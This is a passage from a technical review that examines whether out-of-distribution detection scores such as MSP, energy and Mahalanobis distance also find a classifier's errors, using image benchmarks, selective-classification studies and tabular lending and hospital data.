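Every foreign image in this design belongs to a new class and is therefore an error, but errors on familiar images are left out. Zhang and colleagues write that an ideal system would both recognize unknown classes and classify known ones accurately, yet they include only the first goal in OOD detection. If the network classifies an image of a bird as an aeroplane, the image still counts as ID, and flagging it lowers the detector's score.

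The loss can be large. Suppose a score ranks every image that the classifier gets wrong above every image it gets right, and orders the images randomly within each of those groups. No score could find errors better. But a foreign image outranks only half of the misclassified familiar images on average, so if the classifier's accuracy on familiar images is a, the OOD AUROC is

$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+a).$$

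That is 97.5 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 81.5 for one with 63%. A perfect OOD detector gets 100 even if it orders the familiar images randomly.

Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" version, which adds blurred, restyled and resampled ImageNet pictures to the familiar group. A blurred dog counts as ID because its class is still "dog", whether or not the network recognizes it. They report that every current method performs poorly in this version. Some of the drop in score may come from detectors flagging blurred dogs that the network did misclassify, but an AUROC for foreign against familiar images can't separate those cases from false alarms.

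### Early studies that scored errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both tasks and reported the results separately. The OOD column below combines all the foreign sets for each task.

| Familiar data | Classes | Test error | Error AUROC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1.7% | 97 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.0% | 93 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7% | 87 | 90 |
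| IMDB (film reviews, as text) | 2 | 11.9% | 82 | 94 |

MSP was useful for both tasks, even though its probabilities were far too high. On CIFAR-10, wrong predictions had an average probability of 80%, and images of random noise averaged 77%. MSP could still rank predictions usefully because correct ones tended to have even higher probabilities.

Film review classification is the only two-class task in the table and has the widest gap between the columns. Its out-of-distribution texts were product reviews and snippets by professional film critics. A product review is still favourable or unfavourable, so the classifier may have judged many of them correctly. The OOD AUROC of 94 counts flagging those reviews as a success for MSP even where the classifier was right.

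Hendrycks and Gimpel are inconsistent about whether they included misclassified examples in the in-distribution set for OOD detection. The base rates they report for images suggest that they left them out. Excluding these examples makes the OOD task easier, as later work confirmed.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, set out to detect errors specifically and compared their method with several OOD scores. Their score uses all the class probabilities and rises with $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's own probabilities would differ. (With two classes, this gives the same order as MSP.) They also tested ODIN, an OOD method that applies a temperature to the logits and shifts each input slightly before scoring it. These are the error AUROCs:

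| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response (another name for MSP) | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| ODIN, retuned for errors | 94.2 | 87.1 |
| Energy | 91.1 | 78.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance on softmax outputs | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance on logits, inputs shifted | 84.4 | 50 |
| DOCTOR | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| DOCTOR, inputs shifted | 95.2 | 88.2 |

Energy did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100. Catching 95% of the errors there meant also rejecting 65.4% of the correct predictions with energy, compared with 40.5% with MSP. The Mahalanobis results are weak evidence about the usual version of that score, because Granese and colleagues computed the distance using the network's outputs instead of its internal vectors.

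ODIN's result depends on the retuning. The original settings for OOD detection use a temperature of 1,000, but Granese and colleagues detected errors better with a temperature of 1.3 and no shift of the input, which reduces ODIN to temperature-scaled MSP. They also tested ODIN on CIFAR-10 mixed with foreign images, which made up one in five of the inputs to reject. Its AUROC for finding all the inputs to reject was 94.6 with the new settings and 89.6 with the original ones. When foreign images made up half the inputs to reject, the gap shrank to about two points.

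Small differences in the table aren't reliable, because Granese and colleagues had no validation data and chose settings that gave favourable results on average over the test sets. They also tested a second version of DOCTOR, which thresholds (1 − m)/m, where m is the largest probability. Without a temperature or an input shift, this version ranks images the same way as MSP, so the two AUROCs should be equal, but the reported values for CIFAR-10 are 68.5 and 93.8. The difference must come from how the curves were computed, perhaps from the choice of thresholds. If this were the only study, it would also be doubtful that the OOD scores are weak at detecting errors, but later studies found the same pattern.

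### A joint benchmark

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that many papers say they aim to detect a classifier's failures but then test how well a method detects "outliers" instead. Under covariate shift, it isn't clear what an outlier is. For example, if a network is trained to tell apes from bears, a picture of an ape from a breed that was absent from training could reasonably count as either ID or OOD, but it is still clear whether the network called it a bear.

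Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields on six image sets, using the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the error rate on the images the model does not reject, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of images kept), so lower is better. The two classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), which combines local patterns in an image, and a vision transformer (ViT) already pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100, converted to percentages. The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance come from OOD detection.

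| Test images | CNN, MSP | CNN, maximum logit | ViT, MSP | ViT, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar population | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Subclasses absent from training | 23.0 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 28.9 | 31.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 32.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 53.3 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 47.0 |

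MSP is better in the first three rows, where the right answer is among the classifier's labels. The OOD scores are better only when the images belong to new classes, and even then not consistently. Across all six image sets, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat MSP over the whole range of failures. The best results on familiar images and under covariate shift mostly came from MSP or from MSP averaged over 50 runs of the network with some units randomly switched off.

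The new-class rows somewhat overstate how well the OOD scores perform. Jaeger and colleagues removed the misclassified familiar images from those tests so that flagging them would neither help nor hurt a score. Those errors would still occur in deployment.

MSP is also sensitive to numerical precision. When one logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the largest probability to exactly 1, so all such images get the same score. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer, MSP had an error AUROC of 85.9 at the usual 32-bit precision and 94.9 at 64-bit. Some methods reported to beat MSP may therefore have done so because of this rounding. For a two-class network with a single logit z, ranking rows by |z| avoids the problem.

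### Good at one task, poor at the other

The clearest reversal comes from *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024), which built seven OOD tests around one network that classifies photographs of places, such as bedrooms and campsites. The easiest test used house numbers as the foreign images. The harder ones used ImageNet pictures, in some cases after the researchers had decided class by class which were foreign to a classifier of places.

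MSP had the lowest OOD AUROC of the six methods on five of the seven tests. When every ImageNet class that shared no name with a place class counted as out-of-distribution, MSP scored 64.4, the maximum logit 69.8, and a separate one-class classifier trained on the network's internal features 71.3. But when Recalcati and colleagues used the methods to find which photographs of places the network had misclassified, MSP had the highest AUROC, at 77.7. The maximum logit scored 70.8 and the one-class classifier 47.2, slightly worse than chance.

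They attribute the reversal to the softmax function, which forces the probabilities of the known classes to add up to one. This constraint helps when every test image belongs to a known class but hurts when some images belong to none. The one-class classifier learns only what familiar images look like, so it isn't trained to find the network's mistakes. These results come from a single network, but Jaeger and colleagues found the same pattern on other data.

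A good OOD detector does not entirely ignore misclassified images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) split the familiar images of CIFAR-10 by whether the network had classified them correctly, and measured how well four detectors separated each group from foreign images. FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% for correctly classified images and from 39% to 85% for misclassified ones, and every detector's FPR95 was at least twice as high for the misclassified images.

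This is a weakness in OOD detection, because the detectors confuse the network's mistakes with foreign images, but it partly helps error detection, because the mistakes look more suspect than the correct predictions. To see how much it helps, suppose FPR95 here is the share of familiar images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the foreign ones, and consider 10,000 familiar images, 500 of which the network misclassifies.

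| | Detector with the lowest FPR95s | Another detector |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 against correct images | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| FPR95 against misclassified images | 38.8% | 77.1% |
| Errors flagged, of 500 | 194 | 386 |
| Correct predictions flagged, of 9,500 | 1,047 | 1,520 |
| Errors among flagged familiar images | 16% | 20% |

The second detector is worse at distinguishing foreign images from familiar ones, but it catches twice as many errors. It also flags fewer correct predictions for each error it catches, about four compared with about five for the first detector. Both detectors flag errors on familiar images at well above the 5% base rate.

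LeVine and colleagues' detector seems to work partly because it learns from the network's mistakes. An extra layer learns to lower confidence on training images that the network misclassifies, and it later lowers confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) images too. When they trained the detector on handwritten digits, its OOD AUROC fell from 95.5 to 7.9 as training accuracy rose from 88% to 98%, which left few mistakes to learn from. A good OOD result can therefore come from something close to error detection, though the separate one-class classifier shows that it doesn't have to.

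### Which scores win where

Even on OOD detection alone, the ranking of methods changes with the datasets. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and a distance method of their own on 16 pairs of familiar and foreign image sets, and none of the four beat any other on all 16. They also built two artificial datasets with two features each. In the first, the foreign points lie far from both the data and the decision boundary, so the network is very confident about them. MSP gets an OOD AUROC of 0 and a distance score gets 100. In the second, the foreign points lie close to the boundary and next to a few stray familiar points. MSP gets 100 and the distance score gets 32.5.

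In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised May 2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for patterns in this instability. They compared 20 scores on two main architectures: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups.

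They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, to measure each foreign set's distance from the familiar images, and sorted the sets into near, mid and far. They then ranked the scores in many test runs and used significance tests to find the group statistically tied with the best one. They assessed errors on familiar images separately and, like Jaeger and colleagues, compared foreign images only with correctly classified familiar ones.

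| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | MSP, GEN, learned confidence | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Mid-OOD | Energy, CTM, fDBD | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

GEN is a generalized entropy, so the leading scores for errors all come from class probabilities or from a confidence output that the network learns in training. CTM, fDBD and NNGuide use the position of the internal vector relative to the classes, the decision boundaries or the stored training vectors. Kernel PCA error, Residual and ViM measure how much of that vector the usual directions of the training data fail to reproduce. (pNML measures uncertainty in the last layer.)

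The first row of the table is the most relevant to error detection and the most stable. The best OOD score changed with the architecture and with the distance of the foreign images, while the best error scores stayed much the same. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name only the scores that dominate, and others may tie with them on particular datasets. The tests also don't cover errors on familiar classes under covariate shift.

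Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the shifting OOD results to the geometry of the networks' internal vectors. In a well-trained classifier, the vectors of each class tend to bunch tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. This pattern is called neural collapse. They measured the degree of neural collapse in each VGG-13 network and fitted a model that uses it to predict which OOD scores will do well. They then applied the model to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best available score was smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice, by 51% on near-OOD images and 84% on far-OOD ones. They tested the model only for choosing OOD detection scores, not for choosing scores that find errors.

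### What may not carry over to tables

**Many classes.** The image studies only partly tested this contrast. Most of their tasks have between 10 and 1,000 classes, but the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues includes a tumour-detection task with two. MSP and entropy have identical results on that task, as they must with two classes. On CIFAR-100 with the CNN, the results are 7.0% for MSP and 7.7% for entropy. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the number of classes from 10 to 200, and found that their predictor did only modestly worse without the identity of the network's training dataset as an input. That finding doesn't extend to two classes, because two class means, measured from the overall mean, always point in opposite directions. The angle between them therefore can't be used to distinguish a good network from a bad one.

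**Pretrained representations.** In both image benchmarks, the vision transformers were pretrained and the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were not, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. Jaeger and colleagues found that the transformer made fewer errors on most datasets, while the scores ranked its errors about as well as the CNN's. A bank that trains a small network on its own loans has no such pretraining, and any claim about how that changes the ranking of scores on its data is an inference until somebody tests it on tables.

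Tajwar and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects detection on images, though only for OOD detection. With the full training sets, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. With a tenth of the data, it beat ODIN on only three. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. Many tables are small, so the same problem could arise there, but the image results don't establish how much data a table would need.

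A house number is plainly not a bird, but a foreign loan application has the same columns as a familiar one and often ordinary values in each. This contrast between images and tables is an inference, and it is not always sharp, because images can be ambiguous too. Recalcati and colleagues show an ImageNet picture labeled "alp" that the places network classified as "mountain". The standard design counts the picture as foreign and the prediction as an error, although most users would accept the prediction. The researchers had to sort hundreds of classes by hand to deal with such cases. In a table, a researcher usually has to define "foreign" by something outside the features, such as a hospital, a region or a year.

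Image benchmarks have little label noise, because most people would agree that a photograph shows a truck, but a table may record a loan as repaid because the data ended a month before the borrower defaulted. Wrong labels don't affect the OOD AUROC, which doesn't use them, but they can greatly lower the error AUROC. Suppose a two-class network is truly wrong on 5% of rows, and a score ranks every true error above every correct prediction. If 5% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, half of the recorded errors are really correct predictions, which the score ranks no higher on average than other correct predictions. Its measured error AUROC drops from 100 to about 75. This example is a calculation, and this report doesn't test how label noise affects the ranking of real scores.

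## Tabular experiments that count wrong predictions

Few studies appear to test directly whether OOD scores find the errors of tabular networks. Such a study would involve training a network on a table and reporting the error AUROC of several OOD scores on the test rows. Some comparisons of detectors on tables measure only OOD detection. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) tests a new detector against MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and energy, with ID rows as the positives and OOD rows as the negatives. *CCD* (2026) compares 17 detectors on 14 tables by how well they find rows from a class missing from the training data. Like the standard image benchmarks, neither comparison measures errors on ID data.

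Some other experiments do count wrong predictions on tables, although each lacks part of what a direct test needs.

### Eighteen methods on 24 tables

The largest of these is *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, by Pugnana, Perini and colleagues. It compares 18 selective-classification methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tables. The tables have about 1,900 to 349,000 training rows, and several are about credit. For 17 tables, the network is an FT-Transformer, which turns each column into a vector and uses attention to relate the columns to one another. For the other seven, it is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

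The methods differ mainly in where they get their confidence from:

| Source of confidence | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class | The network learns an additional "abstain" output | Deep Gamblers, SAT |
| A selection output | The network learns which inputs to answer while it learns to classify | SelectiveNet |
| The class probabilities | The method uses the largest softmax probability | MSP |
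| Several networks | The method combines ten networks that started from different random weights | Ensemble entropy, ensemble MSP |
| A second network | Another network learns to predict the classifier's loss, or its probability for the true class | REG, SELE, ConfidNet |

None of the 18 methods measures distance from the training data or models the density of the inputs, so the benchmark can't show whether a Mahalanobis score or an autoencoder finds errors that MSP misses. MSP was hard to beat, even for methods designed to find errors.

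Pugnana and colleagues set each method's threshold on separate calibration rows to reach a chosen coverage, from 99% down to 70%. They divided the network's error rate on the accepted inputs by the error rate of always predicting the most common class on those same inputs. A ratio of 0 means the network made no errors, and a ratio of 1 means it did no better than the constant prediction. Rejecting inputs at random would leave the ratio about the same.

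The ratio can understate how much abstention helps when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of 1,000 loans default and the network misclassifies 5% of the 1,000, so the ratio is 0.5. The bank then sets aside the 300 loans with the least certain predictions. If 5% of the remaining 700 loans default and the network misclassifies 2% of the 700, the ratio is 0.4. The error rate has fallen by 60%, but the ratio by only 20%.

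These are the average ratios for the two best and two worst methods in each group of datasets:

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | | |
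| SELE | | | 0.252 | 0.217 |

The averages group the datasets by number of classes and mix tables with images. But 18 of the 24 two-class datasets are tables, compared with six of the 20 others, so the two-class averages are the closest to a result for tables alone. In those averages, MSP and the ensemble of ten networks are practically equal. The ensemble has a clearer advantage with more classes, where its ratio is about 8% lower than MSP's. The averages don't show whether that difference comes from the images or from the larger number of classes.

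REG trains a second network to predict the classifier's errors from the inputs. On two-class data, its ratio falls only from 0.544 to 0.529 when it rejects 30% of the inputs, which is little better than random rejection. REG uses half of the training data for the classifier and the other half for the error predictor. This helps explain why its classifier starts out worse, but not why rejecting inputs helps so little. Errors may be hard to learn to predict from a few thousand rows, particularly when many of them come from chance in the outcome.

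Ensemble MSP had the best average rank at every coverage, but Pugnana and colleagues don't list MSP as significantly worse at any coverage. Between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods were statistically tied with the best, depending on the coverage and the number of classes. They trained each network once and resampled only the test inputs, so their tests don't include the variation from retraining. An ensemble of ten also takes about ten times as long to train, which is a lot of extra training for a difference of 0.003 at 99% coverage.

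### Whom the network sets aside

An average error rate doesn't show which people a method passes to the loan officer. Pugnana and colleagues examined this on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of the cases. Five are tabular, including two on credit. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the accepted inputs was less than half its share of all inputs for 11 of the 18 methods.

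In one of the credit tables, the rare class is the 22% of borrowers who default. Out of 1,000 borrowers, a value of 0.5 would mean 77 defaulters among the 700 accepted and 143 among the 300 rejected. Nearly half of the cases the loan officer reviews would then be defaulters. Pugnana and colleagues worry that officers would come to treat a rejection by the model as evidence against the applicant.

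This imbalance can occur even when error detection works well. If a network misses many defaulters and gets most repayers right, its errors are mostly defaulters, and a method that finds errors must reject defaulters more often. Two of the 18 methods, AUCross and PluginAUC, kept the class mix almost unchanged. They are designed to preserve how well the model ranks defaulters above repayers among the accepted cases. PluginAUC was significantly worse than the leading methods on error rate in at least one comparison.

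A bank may also want to limit the error rate and let the coverage vary. Pugnana and colleagues tested this with an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that should keep the error rate below a target with 99.9% probability. Their strictest target was a tenth of the constant prediction's error rate. At that target, ensemble MSP made predictions for 48% of the inputs on average, with an error rate about a third of the target. REG's error rate was almost three times the target. These averages again combine tables and images.

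### An OOD test with images of noise

The benchmark's OOD test used only the 20 image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues gave the networks images made of random pixels. An ideal method would reject all of these images, but no method did so on every dataset. On a dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise at every coverage level, and only REG and ensemble entropy rejected all of it.

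Averaged over datasets and coverages, ensemble entropy accepted 22% of the noise images and ensemble MSP accepted 35%, the two lowest shares. But ensemble MSP ranked first for errors on ordinary inputs, where ensemble entropy was significantly worse than the leaders at least once. REG was one of the worst methods at reducing errors, although it rejected all the noise images on the tissue dataset.

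The two ensemble scores differ when the networks disagree. Suppose one network gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and another gives him a 10% chance. The largest probability from each network is 0.9, so ensemble MSP, which averages these values, is also 0.9, indicating high confidence. If ensemble entropy uses the averaged probabilities, 50% and 50%, it is at its maximum. Networks may well disagree like this on an input unlike anything in their training data, which would help ensemble entropy reject noise. On ordinary inputs, most errors may come from rows where all ten networks give similarly uncertain predictions.

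The noise test provides little evidence about tabular data. It contains no tables, and a random-pixel image has no correct label, so the test can't measure how well a detector separates right predictions from wrong ones. The closest equivalent for a bank would be an application with random numbers in every column, which simple range checks would often catch.

### An OOD flag for loan applicants

*Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (Chen, 2022) also uses one of the 24 tables, *Give Me Some Credit*, as its dataset. The table describes borrowers by ten features, including income, debts and how often they have paid late, and records whether each became seriously delinquent. Chen addresses a real source of shift in lending. A bank sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved, so a model trained on those outcomes learns from few people like those the bank used to refuse.

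Chen trained ten networks, each with one hidden layer of two units, from different random starting weights. The prediction was the mean of their predicted default probabilities, and the OOD score was the variance. Applicants with a variance above 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points) went into the "unconfident" set.

To test the flag, Chen imitated a bank's approval process. A first network predicted default for about 2% of the borrowers. Chen removed these borrowers from the training data, trained the ten networks on the rest, and checked whether the ensemble flagged similar borrowers in the test set. The ensemble flagged 5.4% of the test set, including 96.2% of the borrowers that the first network would have refused. These borrowers made up about 36% of those flagged.

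This is a good result for OOD detection, but the evaluation gives no error rate for either set. The dataset contains the outcomes of the excluded borrowers, so Chen could easily have compared the error rates. Chen reports an AUC of 81.0 for the whole test set, but that measures how well the networks rank defaulters above repayers, not how well the variance ranks errors above correct predictions.

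The evaluation also includes no confidence baseline such as MSP, which matters because the variance of a probability depends heavily on the probability itself. If the networks' log-odds for an applicant have a standard deviation of s around a mean that corresponds to probability p, then the probabilities have a standard deviation of approximately

$$s\,p\,(1-p).$$

If the log-odds have a standard deviation of s = 0.2, the probabilities for an applicant at p = 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.05, well above Chen's threshold. For an applicant at p = 0.02, it is 0.004, well below the threshold. The networks disagree equally about both applicants on the log-odds scale, but only the first is flagged. The second would be flagged only if the standard deviation of the log-odds reached about 1.6.

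If s were 0.2 for everyone, Chen's rule would flag every applicant with a predicted default probability between about 20% and 80%. Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2 would flag the same applicants, and so would a threshold on MSP. The OOD score differs from MSP only because s varies between applicants. The excluded borrowers in Chen's test were those with the highest predicted risk, so the second set of networks probably also gave them unusually high default probabilities. A threshold on the predicted probability alone might have found most of them.

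On the full dataset, Chen's rule flags 3% of borrowers. Many of them have long records of late payment, and three features that count late payments account for over 90% of total feature importance in the networks. One flagged borrower had been at least 90 days late 15 times, compared with an average of 0.21. A prediction that he will default might well be correct, even though he is unusual.

Chen's second stage tries to reach a decision on the flagged borrowers by searching for a similar but less risky profile on which the networks agree, such as one with fewer late payments. If risk can only rise with late payments, the prediction for that profile is a lower bound on the flagged borrower's risk. This leaves 89.0% of the flagged borrowers undecided at a risk threshold of 50%, and 9.6% of them, or about 0.3% of all borrowers, at a threshold of 10%.

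A high lower bound can justify refusing a loan but never granting one, so at the 10% threshold the bank would refuse about nine in ten flagged borrowers. The results show how many cases remain undecided, but not how many of the refused borrowers would have repaid. The method also depends on choosing the right features. Chen lists monthly income among the features that should increase the risk of default, which is surprising and may be a misprint.

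### Predictions on rows after an OOD flag

Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, report how well models predict on rows flagged by an OOD detector. For each of ten tables, they graphed the detector's scores and chose a cut-off in the tail by hand. They used temperature scaling for some tables and OpenMax for the others. OpenMax estimates the chance that an input belongs to an unknown class from how far its logits lie from those typical of the known classes. The researchers then trained models on the unflagged rows and tested them on the flagged ones.

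Six of the datasets are classification tasks. The table below gives two error rates for logistic regression, both derived from the reported accuracies. The first is for a model trained and tested on an ordinary split, and the second is for a model trained on unflagged rows and tested on flagged rows.

| Dataset | Detector | Error, ordinary test | Error, flagged rows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
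| Adult | OpenMax | 21.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| Covertype | Temperature scaling | 39.6% | 56.5% | 1.4 |
| Aloi | OpenMax | 76.8% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| Jannis | Temperature scaling | 43.6% | 52.6% | 1.2 |
| Helena | OpenMax | 80.3% | 95.3% | 1.2 |
| Higgs | OpenMax | 38.3% | 43.2% | 1.1 |

Flagged rows have a higher error rate in every table, but the increase is large only on Adult. On Higgs, a reviewer would find 43 errors per hundred flagged rows, compared with 38 per hundred rows in an ordinary test set.

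Even these increases are weak evidence that the flags find errors. Ginanjar and colleagues used the drop in performance to confirm that their cut-offs had separated the OOD rows, so the drop isn't an independent test of the flags. Removing the flagged rows from training may also have caused some of the errors, because a logistic regression that had seen similar rows might have predicted them better. To test error detection, they would have needed to keep one trained model fixed and check which of its errors the detector ranked highest.

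The Adult result is odd because the task has only two answers, whether or not a person's income exceeds a threshold. A model that is wrong 73.3% of the time on such a task would be wrong only 26.7% of the time if all its predictions were reversed. The cut-off may have removed most examples of one class from a region of the table, so that the logistic regression learned the opposite pattern there.

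Other models did much better on the same flagged rows. Ginanjar and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many of a class's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. On the flagged Adult rows, a plain neural network scored 0.508, their method 0.831, and XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, 0.925. F1 isn't directly comparable with accuracy, but the spread suggests that many of the flagged rows were predictable. A bank that used XGBoost and rejected its predictions on all flagged rows could lose many correct ones.

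The share of a model's errors that the flags catch also depends on the size of the flagged set. Ginanjar and colleagues report only that it is smaller than the unflagged set. If it made up 3% of Adult, and the model erred on 73.3% of the flagged rows and 20.2% of the rest (its error rate on the unflagged training rows), the flagged rows would contain about 10% of all the errors.

### Conformal sets from tabular foundation models

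In 2026 several studies examined the uncertainty of tabular foundation models. The best known is TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. These studies come closer to measuring error than most OOD papers, because they compare a model's uncertainty estimates with the true outcomes. But they measure error over groups of rows or whole datasets, not for each row.

In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested four foundation models and seven other models on 112 tables with at most 10,000 rows and ten classes. They used conformal prediction, which replaces the single predicted label with the set of labels whose predicted probability passes a cut-off. They set the cut-off using separate labelled rows so that the set would contain the true label for a chosen share of new rows, here 90%, if the new rows came from the same population as the labelled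 ones.

A 90% average can hide a group of rows with much lower coverage. (Coverage in conformal prediction means how often the set contains the true label, not how many rows the model answers.) De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore grouped the test rows by the size of their sets and reported the coverage of the worst group. Here are some of the averages, with an AUC that measures how well each model separates the classes:

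| Model | Type | AUC | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Foundation model | 0.890 | 0.494 |
| TabPFN v2 | Foundation model | 0.889 | 0.496 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.862 | 0.540 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.833 | 0.508 |
| Logistic regression | Linear model | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance-based classifier | 0.815 | 0.637 |

De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that foundation models gain accuracy at the expense of reliable uncertainty estimates. The foundation models score only a few points below boosted trees on these tables, but on 20 synthetic tables with heavy noise and poorly separated classes, they averaged 0.614 and the boosted trees 0.840. The ordinary multilayer perceptron scores about as low as the foundation models, so the weakness isn't limited to pretrained models.

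Part of the trade-off could come from the measure. A two-class model that is right 95% of the time gives the true label a probability above one half on about 95% of rows, so a cut-off that the true label exceeds on only 90% of rows must lie above one half. No row can have two labels above such a cut-off, and a row with probabilities of 55% and 45% may have none, which leaves its set empty. An empty set never contains the true label. If empty sets count as a group, this model's worst-group coverage is 0 because the model is too accurate for the 90% target. De Melo Costa and colleagues don't state how they treat empty sets.

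A less accurate two-class model does not have this problem. Suppose it gives one label to 600 of 1,000 rows and both labels to the other 400. The sets with both labels always contain the true one, so all 100 misses allowed by the 90% target fall on the 600 single labels, which are right 83% of the time. For this kind of model, a worst-group coverage near 0.5 would mean that the single labels are hardly better than random guesses. That is hard to reconcile with an AUC near 0.89, so empty sets or very small groups probably account for some of the low averages.

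In either case, the benchmark doesn't rank individual errors. In the example, 100 of the 600 single-label sets are wrong, but all 600 have the same size, so set size can't be used to decide which to check first. The class probabilities that produced the sets could rank them, but that would be the same as using MSP.

### Average intervals and whole datasets

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, June 2026) covers only regression, where the outcome is a number and there are no misclassifications to find. It compares TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict from the similarity between inputs and also provide a variance. Each model gives an interval meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time. An interval's score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so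 lower is better. An interval from 10 to 14 scores 4 if the outcome is 12, and 44 if the outcome is 15.

The more accurate model didn't always have the better intervals. On a buckling problem with four inputs, 40 training rows and little noise, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.174 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.419 for TabPFN. Yet its interval score was worse (1.567 versus 0.656), because its intervals were very narrow and almost all of its score came from outcomes that fell outside them. With 160 rows, the Gaussian process was better on both measures. In general, Johnson and colleagues found that Gaussian processes often did better with scarce data, and that TabPFN was highly competitive on complex problems with enough data.

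These interval scores are averages over thousands of test rows, so a model could score well by giving every row an interval of the same sensible width. Such intervals would be useless for choosing which predictions to check. To find out whether the intervals help with this choice, Johnson and colleagues would have to test whether rows with wider intervals also have larger errors. *TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) does not examine individual errors either, because its confidence intervals are for average outcomes and treatment effects.

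*Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (Hu and Ghelichi, July 2026) examines when TabPFN v2 can be trusted on a whole dataset. Hu and Ghelichi generated synthetic two-class tables whose points lie on shapes such as circles, spheres and knots, so they knew the true probability of each label for every row. If TabPFN gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, its confidence is off by 0.2. They averaged the size of this gap over each dataset.

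Hu and Ghelichi then linked each row's internal vector to its four nearest neighbours in every layer and tracked how the resulting network of points split into pieces and formed loops across layers. On 45 datasets built from a warped circle, the number of pieces had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average confidence gap. But it had a similar correlation, 0.94, with the difficulty level they had set for each dataset, so it may mostly indicate how noisy or distorted the input data are.

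The relationship was weaker across all six shapes. In 180 runs, the number of pieces correlated at 0.51 with the confidence gap but only 0.25 with the observed error rate. For one shape, the trefoil knot, more fragmented representations had lower error rates. A bank could perhaps use such a measure to decide whether to trust TabPFN on a new table, but it couldn't use it to pick out the salaried employee who will default. Hu and Ghelichi acknowledge that their measures don't identify which rows lower reliability.

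## Experiments on hospital records with corrupted values, excluded patients and other hospitals

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues counted errors on tabular data but included no distance-based or density-based scores. Two studies of intensive-care patients include both types of score, and the origin of their out-of-distribution rows is known. The earlier study is *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020). The later one is *Unmasking the Chameleons* by Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025.

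Both studies train networks to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, and both mainly measure OOD detection. In an appendix, Ulmer and colleagues also report how well the networks predicted deaths among the foreign patients. Those figures change how several of the detection results should be interpreted.

### Patients, networks and detectors

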